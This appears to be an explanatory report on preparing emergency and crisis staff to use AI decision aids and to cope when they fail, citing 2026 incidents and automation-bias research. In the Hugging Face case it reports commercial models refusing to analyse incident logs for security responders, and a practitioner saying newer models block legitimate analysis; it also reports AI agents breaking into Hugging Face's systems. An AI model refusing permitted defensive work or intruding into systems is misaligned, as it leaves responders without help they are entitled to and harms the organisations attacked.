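# Training crisis staff to work with AI tools and without them

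## What tools do crisis staff use, and what must training prepare them for?

Crisis staff coordinate or carry out the response to an emergency. They include dispatchers who answer calls, emergency managers who run a county's flood response, clinicians who receive the injured, operators in a power company's control room, and engineers who contain cyberattacks. Many now use AI decision aids, which are machine-learning software that summarises, predicts, ranks or recommends while a person decides. They also use conventional tools, which do the same jobs without AI and range from ordinary software and radio to paper forms and maps. An agency that buys an AI aid for emergencies also has to train its staff to continue without it, because the aid may fail during an emergency.

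### A shift in an emergency operations centre

An emergency operations centre is the physical or virtual room from which a city, county or state coordinates its response to a disaster. Its staff work mainly with information and mostly leave tasks such as fighting fires and clearing roads to other organisations. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo et al., 2026), a study of the US market for the research organisation RAND, describes emergency managers as connectors between these organisations, which include hospitals, utilities, police forces and charities.

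In this composite example, a duty officer starts work at six in the morning during a river flood. Several hundred field reports, weather bulletins and social media posts have come in overnight, and a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to generate text, summarises them on one page. Image-recognition software sorts aerial photographs by how badly damaged each building looks. In the dispatch centre, another program transcribes calls and ranks them by urgency. By ten, the officer needs an evacuation alert and asks a chatbot to draft one. Suppliers sell products for each of these jobs, but few centres will have them all.

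Staff do nearly everything else that morning with conventional tools: radio, telephone, mapping software, the shared incident log and the public warning system that sends the alert. Dispatch was fast before AI arrived. A visitor writing for NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, watched a call analyst in Dallas verify a location, type the details into the computer-aided dispatch system and hand the call over within seconds, while tracking another serious incident.

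Some AI tools are already in use. In Hamilton County, Tennessee, software picks out keywords in live emergency calls and alerts a supervisor, who can then listen in, according to CISA (2025), the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. Other uses are still mostly ideas. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports on workshops and interviews in which 49 people from 37 organisations suggested 40 possible uses. Using AI to make sense of incoming information drew by far the most interest.

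Alert drafting shows fairly well what the software can and cannot contribute. Jeannette Sutton, a disaster researcher at the University at Albany, ran a real flood alert from a New Mexico county through a model built by the start-up EM1, in a demonstration for the US environmental magazine Grist. The original did not say who had sent it or which places should evacuate, and it misspelled "breached". The model's version had a sender, clear instructions and a warning against driving through floodwater. It also had blanks where the location, the evacuation area and the source of updates should go. Somebody in the operations centre still has to know those. (Sutton judged the new text far better, but EM1 trained the model on her research, so she is not a neutral judge.)

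### How far AI has spread

Grist reported in October 2026 that most emergency management agencies do not permit their employees to use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images. Most of the experts it interviewed believe that state and local staff use it widely anyway, through personal or free accounts. The Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) also reports that some staff enter only public information into their own chatbot accounts because their organisation's guidance is unclear. Nobody seems to have counted these users, so the claim of wide use rests on experts' impressions.

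A case from the same month shows why the habit matters for training. After Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast as a category 3 storm, a county emergency manager in Alabama wanted to draw people's attention to the local risk. He asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where a "sting jet", a narrow band of very strong wind, might threaten the coast, and published the result, which was meteorologically wrong. Laura Myers, who directs the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, heard about the case from a meteorologist and told Grist. The account is therefore second-hand, and it doesn't specify the error or whether anyone acted on it.

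The best source for numbers is Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025), a survey sent to every state agency and to 7,164 local ones. IAEM (2025), the emergency managers' professional association, reports that over 1,700 emergency managers took part, with response rates of nearly 24% among local jurisdictions and 73% among states. Jensen and colleagues report that 23% of local offices and 58% of state offices had access to AI of any kind, and only 11% at either level had it in house. Offices serving more than 500,000 people were over twice as likely to have access as those serving fewer than 50,000. These figures measure access rather than use, and they probably understate access today because they are more than a year old and the market moves quickly.

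In a separate survey by Deloitte (2025), 79% of state offices wanted AI or machine learning that they were not yet using, though the survey drew only 42 responses from 55 state and territory agencies. Training seems to lag behind both demand for these tools and access to them. In *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI*, PowerDMS reported from a 2026 survey of 1,975 police, fire, ambulance, prison and dispatch staff that agencies were taking up AI tools without consistent policies or training. The finding fits what the emergency managers say, although PowerDMS sells software to such agencies and has an interest in it.

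### Five ways to lose an AI aid

"The system is down" covers only one of the ways in which staff can lose an aid.

| Kind of loss | What happens | Does it announce itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | The aid, the network or the supplier's servers stop working | Almost always |
| Silent failure | The aid keeps producing plausible output that is wrong | No |
| Refusal | The aid works but declines a request, for instance when a safety filter blocks a question about a toxic gas | Usually, though a partial answer can hide it |
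| Withdrawal | The supplier ends or restricts the product, or an authority forbids its use | Usually, but perhaps at short notice |
| Compromise | An attacker disables the aid or tampers with it or its data | Only when the damage shows |

Outages are the easiest problem to foresee. Jensen and colleagues examined 1,179 AI products with possible uses in emergency management and found that about 78% need a continuous internet connection. Another 11% can keep working through brief interruptions, and 10% work fully offline. Most of these products run on the supplier's computers, which can fail or overload even when the local connection is working. 68% of the suppliers do not advertise round-the-clock technical help.

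Buyers can overlook the commercial reasons a tool might be withdrawn. Suppliers change direction, get bought or drop products. Roughly one product in five is an add-on that needs another product to work, so an agency can lose a tool because of a decision about a different one.

The Alabama graphic was one of the silent failures, because no error message appeared and the picture looked like a forecast. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the same problem in automatic controllers, which can camouflage a developing fault by correcting for it, so that the operator sees nothing odd until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", although people often admire systems that degrade gracefully. A language model that fills a gap in its information with a fluent guess does not fail obviously.

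These losses show what staff need to be able to do. When a tool goes down, is withdrawn or flatly refuses a task, staff depend on their unaided performance, which is how well a person or team does the task without the AI aid, and on a fallback, the planned way of continuing when a usual tool is unavailable or no longer trusted. When a failure is silent or tampering is hidden, staff have to notice the problem, because no fallback helps a team that does not know it needs one. When the aid works, as on an ordinary day, staff have to use it well by giving it jobs that suit it, supplying the facts it lacks and checking its output as closely as the stakes demand. Someone who distrusts every output and redoes all the work also loses the benefit of the aid.

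These three abilities depend on one another. The experts Grist interviewed expect a seasoned emergency manager to work faster with a chatbot's drafts, but they expect an inexperienced one in a hurry not to know how to judge them. The Alabama official could have caught his error with a conventional tool, by phoning a meteorologist before he published. To think of doing so, he would have needed some idea of what a sting jet is and how a chatbot generates a picture of one.

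### What an emergency adds

Time pressure is the obvious difficulty. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, described to Grist an official who sent his only alert fifteen years ago and now has a chemical plume approaching, a phone ringing and a radio blaring. Dale concludes that the AI will probably write a better alert than the official. He may well be right, which is a problem for training because staff have the least time to check the AI's work when it is most useful.

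Training must also prepare staff for unfamiliar events. Written procedures cannot cover every event, as Bainbridge observed, so organisations expect people to fill the gaps. An AI tool trained on data from past floods may be least reliable in a flood unlike them, when staff have no experience of their own to check its advice against.

Tired people check less, and many crisis staff are already tired when they start work. A 2025 survey of US dispatch centres by NENA, the dispatchers' association, and the supplier Carbyne found that burnout and system outages were both rising (EMS1, *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout*, 2025). More than half of the local emergency management agencies in the Argonne National Laboratory study have one permanent full-time employee or none, so staff cannot always ask a colleague to check their work.

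Finally, networks fail or become overloaded in disasters, such as when a storm brings down phone masts or everyone in the county uses their phone at once. An emergency can therefore disable the 78% of products that need a continuous connection.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London, and her short paper concerned chemical works and similar plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her central argument goes roughly as follows:

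1. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the operator to watch it and to step in when it fails.
2. Skill and working knowledge last only with use, so an operator who mostly watches will lose them.
3. The operator steps in when something has already gone wrong, which is when the work is hardest.
4. Therefore the operator meets the hardest cases with the least practice.

The first premise is that designers regard the operator as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the duty of supervising the automation.

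Bainbridge drew on studies of plant operators for the second premise. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes the output swing back and forth around the target. This manual skill deteriorates without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now perform like a beginner. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. A classroom course alone will not repair the loss, because people taught theory without practical exercises will not understand much of it or remember it for long. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

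The third premise is true almost by definition. A process in trouble needs unusual actions, so the person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average. Instead, that person is out of practice, has a new workload, and doesn't know the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must take over at once cannot do this.

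Bainbridge also thought that operators could not monitor an automated system well. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. If an organisation installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator also has no standard for checking its decisions, so Bainbridge called checking them an impossible task. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that is impractical, practice on a simulator.

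The paper reports no experiment of its own, and its operators were steering continuous physical processes, so its premises may not fully apply to crisis staff with AI aids. Premise 1 holds only in part, because the dispatcher still talks to callers all day and only the tasks that the aid takes over go unpractised. The point about checking also applies more to some tasks than to others. An officer can read a drafted alert in ten seconds, but checking a one-page summary of four hundred reports means going back to the reports. Premise 2 has a different problem in small offices. Dale's imagined official had never practised writing alerts, so he had no skill to lose to automation. Such an office needed training before any AI arrived, and the aid mainly makes that need easier to overlook.

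### Four terms

Later researchers named the effects Bainbridge described and some related ones. Suppose a dispatcher's screen shows an AI-suggested priority beside each call.

Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A dispatcher makes a commission error if they hear a caller mention chest pain but let the call wait because the software marked it "low priority". They make an omission error if a caller whispers that someone is in the house and they pass over the call because the software did not flag it.

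Complacency means checking an automated aid less often than its reliability warrants. For example, a dispatcher may at first read every automatically filled address back to the caller. After months of mostly correct addresses, she reads back only one in ten, although the software still confuses Mill Road with Hill Road about once a week. Complacency can go on for a long time before it causes an error.

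The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty of taking over a task that someone has only been monitoring. If dispatch software freezes after assigning ambulances for three hours, the dispatcher has to find out where each crew is and what it is doing before she can send anyone. She would have known this had she sent the crews herself.

Skill decay is the loss of a learned skill through lack of use. For example, a dispatcher who has accepted suggested priorities for a year must suddenly rank the calls herself, and she struggles to recall questions she once asked from memory. Skill decay differs from being out of the loop, though the two are easily confused because both appear at the moment of takeover. A dispatcher in perfect practice can still be out of the loop, but she can catch up with ten minutes on the radio, which is not enough time to recover a skill that has faded over a year.

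## What happened in 2026 when teams lost tools they relied on?

In 2026, AI suppliers' safety filters blocked requests from a security team investigating a break-in, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using a model many of them liked, and three big AI services failed on the same morning. Email and air traffic communications failed later in the year, so conventional tools may also be unavailable when staff fall back on them.

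The accounts come from companies, officials and journalists, and some of the people quoted had a decision to defend. Nobody measured how well a team worked before and after losing its tool, so the cases show what people turned to and roughly for how long, but not how much better or worse they worked. Only the first case involves a team that lost an AI aid during an emergency response. Most of the people in the others were analysing intelligence, writing software or answering email, and a dispatch centre could fare quite differently.

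### A refusal during an investigation

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In mid-July its security staff discovered that AI agents had broken into part of its systems over a weekend, and they needed to know what the intruders had touched. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders had to put the events in order, list the passwords and keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. They wanted language models to do most of the reading.

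They first sent the material to leading commercial models, which run on the suppliers' computers. The suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a second-hand account, identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

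The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which the Chinese company Z.ai publishes for others to run on their own machines. Hugging Face ran it on its own servers, so the attack data and the credentials in it never left the company. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours, where such work would usually take days, but it did not report how long the change of model took. OpenAI, whose models turned out to be behind the intrusion, confirms that the responders were already reconstructing events with open models when its staff contacted them.

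Hugging Face was better prepared than most companies would have been, because it had servers that could run a large model and open models are its business. But it had not foreseen the refusal, so the responders had to choose a substitute during the incident. The company advises other defenders to prepare before an incident by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also recommends that teams planning to use a commercial model try it on real malicious material before they need it.

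Smaller organisations may struggle to follow this advice. One commenter on the disclosure asked whether a company without big servers could do the same, and another replied that four small machines would be enough, but neither offered a test.

A team might have avoided the block by arranging access to the commercial models in advance. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, names two programmes that control access to the suppliers' most capable models for security work: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Hugging Face did not report whether it had applied to either.

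The objection is fair, and prior approval may be the more practical preparation for a firm without its own servers, but it leaves the team dependent on someone else's permission. SC Media also reports that the US government temporarily restricted access to two of Anthropic's models because of their offensive capability. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told the site that he still uses an older Claude model because newer ones increasingly block legitimate analysis. Approved access would also send the attack data outside the company. A team would do well to have both preparations if it can afford them.

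Hugging Face's responders replaced one AI with another, so the incident did not test how well they work without AI. If GLM-5.2 had also failed, they would have had to analyze the log with conventional tools, which the company estimated would take days. The refusals were at least obvious, whereas the responders might not have noticed that an answer was incomplete.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

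The US military has used Anthropic's models since 2024. Staff relied on Claude to search large datasets and write software, and analysts used it through Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a repost of a BBC report from 5 October, adds that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. A language model does a similar job for the duty officer in a flooded county.

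The Pentagon ordered Claude's removal because of a dispute over its permitted uses, not because the tool had broken down. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of US citizens or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month deadline for removing it. In early March he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its contractors from using its products. (A Reuters report carried by Military Times dates the designation to 3 March, while Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026) gives 5 March.) Contractors had 180 days to certify compliance. An internal memo allowed exemptions only for mission-critical work with "no viable alternative", and units requesting one had to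 submit a plan for limiting the risk.

In some cases, staff went back to searching data by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel, an unnamed official told Reuters. The official thought the change wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". Others were slow to comply and kept building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the two sides would settle before the deadline.

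The return to Excel is the clearest example in these cases of staff replacing an AI aid with a conventional tool. The evidence is one person's remark, and nobody reported how much longer the searches took or whether people missed more. Many of these users had probably stopped using the old methods only recently, since a contractor told Reuters that the department's IT staff hated the order because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". A team that had always used Claude to search the data would have had no earlier method to return to.

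Estimates of how long replacement would take varied. One contractor thought recertifying the affected systems for military use could take months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. Parts of Maven also needed rebuilding because developers had used Anthropic's coding tool to create many of its prompts and workflows.

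By 10 September the department had moved about 90% of the work to other models, its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters. Vincent (2026) quotes him in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* as expecting to finish that month. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was 220 days after Hegseth set the deadline and more than five weeks past it. The BBC could not establish the reason for the delay. An appeals court had upheld the designation on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

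The move away from Claude may have finished later than the official timetable indicates. Michael said that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", but several people told the BBC that staff were still using Claude a week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran, and that Maven was one of the main ways they accessed it. The whole removal took less time than Saunders had predicted for a single system, but the department did not say in its statement whether every replacement had been certified by then or whether some of the work had stopped.

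The department had six months' notice, more than an outage gives, but it had no second model ready. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", and it has since signed contracts with several suppliers. Having more suppliers makes a withdrawal less damaging, but it also gives staff more tools to learn. Michael said that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's model Grok faster. A contractor had complained to Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his own migration and the contractor thought Claude was the best model, so their accounts don't settle which tool is better. If the contractor is right, though, staff who had learned what to check in Claude's answers would have to learn it again for Grok.

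### Three AI services down on one morning

On 3 September, people lost access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok at about the same time. Businesses use these services for office administration, customer service and software development. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the suppliers' own times, all in Pacific Time. A routing error at OpenAI began at about 7:43 a.m., and engineers applied a fix 34 minutes later, but a second round of errors followed. Anthropic's disruption ended by 9:16 a.m. Some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours after an outage at a computing centre in Memphis. ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* says the overlapping disruptions lasted about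 two to three hours. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says the last of the three services was fully restored at 12:38 p.m. Nobody has confirmed a common cause.

The news reports describe the services but not the people who depended on them, so what teams did in those hours is unknown. During the flood, an outage this long could have lasted most of the duty officer's morning before the evacuation alert.

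The outage also exposed a weakness in relying on a second supplier, as the Pentagon now does. A team with accounts at all three companies could have found none of them working. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several suppliers, blamed its problems that morning on the failures of Grok and Claude. Google's Gemini seems to have been less affected, with user complaints but no confirmed full outage. A model on the team's own servers, like the one Hugging Face used, would not have depended on the suppliers.

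Johnny Yu, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told ITPro that organisations which depend heavily on AI have few ways to guarantee that it stays available. They can arrange to switch to another model, but as far as he knows they cannot take the conversation history with them. An officer who has spent the morning telling one chatbot about a flood would have to start again with the next. ITPro also suggests running a reduced service or temporarily returning to manual work, and testing whichever option the organisation chooses. Yu recommends checking an AI's output when service returns, because the same input does not always produce the same answer. Staff therefore need to know how to stop using the tool and how to resume.

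### Failures of ordinary services

A fallback is of little use if it fails along with the AI. Shortly before 1 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 November, Microsoft said it was investigating reports that people could not open their mailboxes. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that email was down for almost 24 hours. Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage* reports that Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and traced the failure to a fault from an earlier network upgrade that came to light after a recent change.

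The Microsoft 365 outage disrupted AI tools as well as email. Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026) lists problems with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and with the connectors that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's products to a customer's Microsoft account. Messages and online meetings in Microsoft Teams mostly kept working. An office that planned to work from its mailboxes if Copilot failed would have lost both at once. The September failures may have overlapped in a similar way, since IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat* mentions an earlier Microsoft 365 outage from 31 August to 3 September, the day the three AI services failed.

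People mostly turned to the telephone. Whittaker reported in *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* that several British police forces had trouble receiving crime reports through their websites and asked the public to ring the non-emergency number. The GMB union said that staff on the emergency and medical advice lines could not refer patients' details in the normal way, which was creating a "massive backlog", although life-threatening call-outs appeared unaffected. Caffrey (2026) reported in *Microsoft outage disrupts Valley agencies, but emergency services continue* that first responders in the Phoenix area kept attending emergencies without reliable email. Some Japanese companies apparently went back to fax machines.

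The Outlook outage also affected emergency managers. WOKV's *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026) reports that New York City's emergency management department warned residents that emails to city agencies might be delayed. Some Americans also said they could not reach 911, but the link to Microsoft is unproven. Cybernews' *911 outage has people fearing the worst* (2026) reports a peak of 298 complaints on an outage-tracking site, and a Florida sheriff's office that had lost its email said its 911 centre was working normally.

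A school district in New York fared worse. After an overnight snowstorm, it could not tell staff who should cover for whom and closed for the day, Education Week reports. Telephones still worked, so the district probably lacked a practised way of reaching everyone without email. In Alexandria, Virginia, which escaped the disruption, the school system's chief information officer asked her colleagues to download whatever they needed for the next few days and prepare their emergency messages. Both precautions take little effort, but they help only if staff complete them before the service fails.

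Air traffic controllers shut down some of their systems as a precaution on 13 November after overloaded switches and routers began supplying inconsistent data, according to The Ritz Herald's *FAA Lifts Nationwide Ground Stop After Communications Failure* (2026). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then stopped departures across the country from 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. Eastern Time. Aircraft already in the air were allowed to land, and officials said that more than 3,000 flights did so safely, according to HeadTopics' *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop*. Controllers thus stopped using the faulty systems before they failed completely, and the FAA cut the controllers' workload to what they could handle without them. A dispatch centre can also shut down a faulty system early, but it cannot stop people from calling.

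The National Weather Service reported nationwide internet and communications problems the same day, with no known connection to the FAA outage, according to The Korea Times' *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage* (2026). Emergency managers who plan to check a doubtful AI forecast with the Weather Service therefore need a second way to reach a forecaster.

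## Why do people do worse when an automated aid fails?

Psychologists have studied for decades how people cope when an automated aid fails. In laboratory experiments, they give volunteers an aid that works well, then break it without warning. Nobody measured how well the teams of 2026 worked after losing their tools. Most of the laboratory volunteers were students at simulated control panels, and none of the experiments below used a language model, so the results apply to crisis staff only by analogy.

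### The first few minutes

When the dispatcher's software freezes after three hours of assigning ambulances, three things can go wrong. The psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) listed them in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA. The operator may not notice the problem, may not understand it, or may have lost the manual skill that the software replaced. The first two can happen after a single quiet morning, while loss of skill takes longer.

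A crisis worker may be slow to notice that an automated aid has failed because she has been attending to something else, such as a caller who needs calming. When she does look, her picture of the situation is out of date. Psychologists call this picture situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Wickens attributes part of the loss of awareness to the generation effect, the tendency to remember things better when we have produced them ourselves.

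Her workload also jumps. She still has the same callers, but now she also has to make the assignments the software used to make and find out what it did before it stopped.

Surprise probably makes all of this worse. Wickens argues that people respond worst to the first failure they meet because they did not expect it at all. Surprise may also narrow a person's thinking, so that she seizes on the first explanation and sticks to it. However, the experiments described here measured overall performance after a first failure and did not separate the effects of surprise from those of inattention or an outdated understanding of the situation.

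### Where attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the studies of complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They argued that the two problems overlap, though researchers had mostly treated them as separate, and that attention is central to both.

In their account, complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A dispatcher with six callers waiting stops reading addresses back because the software seems to be handling them and no one else is attending to the callers. On most days, this may even be a sensible use of her time. Automation bias arises in a similar way when people rely on a recommendation instead of looking at the evidence.

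They also found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and automation bias affected teams as well as individuals. A second person at the desk is therefore not a reliable safeguard, particularly if both people read the same screen.

The review concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is probably too strong. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments from Manzey's laboratory in which people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Seeing the aid fail during training thus seems to make some difference, even if a warning does not.

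In those earlier experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a diagnosis that was wrong. Most of them had not looked at all the readings that would have exposed it. The 2012 experiments suggest, however, that people can follow wrong advice for three different reasons:

- They do not check, or check only part of the evidence.
- They see evidence against the advice and discount it.
- They look at the evidence without taking it in.

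A dispatcher whose software has marked a call "low priority" might skip the rest of the caller's account. She might hear the words "chest pain" and assume that the software has already allowed for them. Or she might hear them while typing and not register them. A rule that staff must always check would help with skipping the account, but it would do little for failing to register the words, because in that case she did listen to the caller.

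Alberdi et al. (2009) doubt that complacency explains as many of these errors as people think. They argue that many come from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty, and that how someone uses a computer's help depends on the particular case, the person's skill and the design of the aid. If a caller is barely audible and the software has usually been right, following it may be the dispatcher's best choice, even when it turns out to be wrong. Telling this dispatcher to be more vigilant would not help, but a better phone line or more practice with faint callers might. Complacency may explain the errors on some calls and uncertainty the errors on others, so an agency reviewing an error should find out which applies before it sends anyone for retraining.

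### How much the aid does

Some aids leave more for a person to do than others. Researchers rank them by degree of automation, which is higher when an aid supports a later stage of the work or takes over more of a stage. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software that picks the words "not breathing" out of a call supports the first stage, and software that identifies a probable cardiac arrest supports the second. A program that recommends an ambulance supports the third, and one that sends the ambulance supports the fourth. Within the third stage, a program that recommends one ambulance has a higher degree of automation than one that offers a choice of three.

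Wickens predicts that more automation will improve people's work while the aid functions but make it worse when the aid fails. He calls this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. He tested the prediction with Linda Onnasch, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey in a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation.

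The experiments had measured such different things that the four could not average the results directly. Instead they ranked the aids in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results as well, and compared the two orders with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside a correction for ties, it is

τ = (C − D) / N

where N is the number of pairs of aids, C is the number of pairs in which the more automated aid goes with the higher score, and D is the number in which it goes with the lower one. Three aids make three pairs. If the score rises with automation in two of them and falls in one, τ is 1/3. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

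| What the experiments measured | Studies | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the aid works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the aid breaks down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Routine performance and performance after a breakdown moved in opposite directions. Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large, so −0.34 does not mean that people did a third worse. The result for situation awareness is also less certain than the average suggests, because four of the 11 studies found no effect and two found the opposite.

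The trade-off looked much steeper in the six experiments that compared aids that only analyse information with aids that also choose an action. In these, τ was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for the return to manual work. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the aid chooses for them. This idea is useful to an agency deciding which functions to switch on, but the −0.90 figure needs caution because only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual work, and both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin.

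In his NASA talk, Wickens described an experiment with a simulated robotic arm that shows what the difference between the aids means in practice. Some participants steered the arm by hand, others steered it with the help of an orange line that marked the right path, and a third group had an autopilot that followed the line for them. The aids worked perfectly for six trials. On the seventh, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the path led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed.

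While everything worked, people did best with the autopilot and second best with the line. When the coordinates were wrong, people with the autopilot did worst. The line had given people some of the benefit, and their performance suffered very little at the end, probably because they were still steering and had to watch where the arm was going. An officer who writes her own alert from an AI summary is like the people with the line, and one who approves a finished alert is closer to those with the autopilot.

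### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among professionals. Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out realistic procedures in a full plant simulator, using a computerised procedure system that offered different degrees of automation. More automation did not reduce the crews' workload or make them worse at handling a failure. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, although the trade-off predicts that it should fall.

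They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. In a separate reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so nobody can deduce from data on simple systems how people will perform in complex ones. If they are right, the meta-analysis is of little use for predicting how people will perform in an emergency operations centre, which is among the most complex workplaces.

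Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom worked on the meta-analysis, answered them with five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most serious is that the procedure system, which was supposed to be the aid, kept working throughout, and the failure was a valve in the plant that did not close. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their handling of a faulty valve, but this would not show how they manage without the aid.

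Their second objection is that the measure of situation awareness recorded whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current readings. A dispatcher can know that ambulance positions are important without knowing where the ambulances are. The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failure. It had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The operators' ratings of being out of the loop did follow the predicted pattern, but according to the reply, Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight.

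The people who replied were defending their own model, but the objection about the valve seems right to the extent that the study did not test the loss of an aid. The kind of failure it did test also matters to crisis staff, because in most emergencies the levee or the gas main fails while the software keeps working. More automation may do no harm in those cases. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe et al., reports a similar result from another complex control setting, where participants felt less workload with more automation in both normal and disrupted periods.

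Wickens and his co-authors accept that the lumberjack effect, in which people cope worse after losing a more automated aid, remains an open question in real workplaces. The evidence so far comes mostly from students doing fairly simple tasks, so an agency has reason to test for the effect in its own exercises rather than assume a particular size.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

An outage and a silent failure may affect people quite differently. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared them in a simulated process-control task. Two groups diagnosed faults with an aid that was right every time for several trials. Then the aid disappeared for one group and gave the other a wrong diagnosis. A control group worked without an aid throughout.

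The correct aid had made people faster and more accurate and had lowered their workload, and all three got worse when it failed. People who lost the aid took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but people whose aid was wrong lost far more accuracy. This is probably because people have to work the problem out themselves when the diagnosis is missing, but can accept a wrong diagnosis without doing so. This suggests that a drill for crisis staff that only switches the tool off will leave out the more dangerous kind of failure, in which the tool gives a wrong answer.

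The two failures were also equally unexpected, because each was the first after a reliable run. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had not separated the type of error from how much people expected it. The effect may be largest for a first failure of this kind. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changes how people use an aid more than a run of successes does, so a second wrong diagnosis would probably fool fewer people.

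Experience in the job does not remove the first-failure effect. In another experiment from Wickens's talk, 48 people with air traffic control experience worked with an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would put one aircraft in conflict with another. Performance dropped markedly on this first failure, but it dropped much less for the half of participants who had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights from the side. The display had helped them only slightly when the advice was good.

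### After twenty hours awake

The three Berlin researchers who conducted the 2012 experiments also ran their simulated task at night. Tired participants relied on the aid less and checked it more, contrary to what one would expect.

Thirty-two engineering students looked after the life-support system of a space capsule, where faults such as leaking valves kept occurring. Half had an aid that only diagnosed the fault. The other half had one that also carried out the repair once they confirmed. Each student did two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and the other from 4 to 8 a.m. after more than 20 hours awake.

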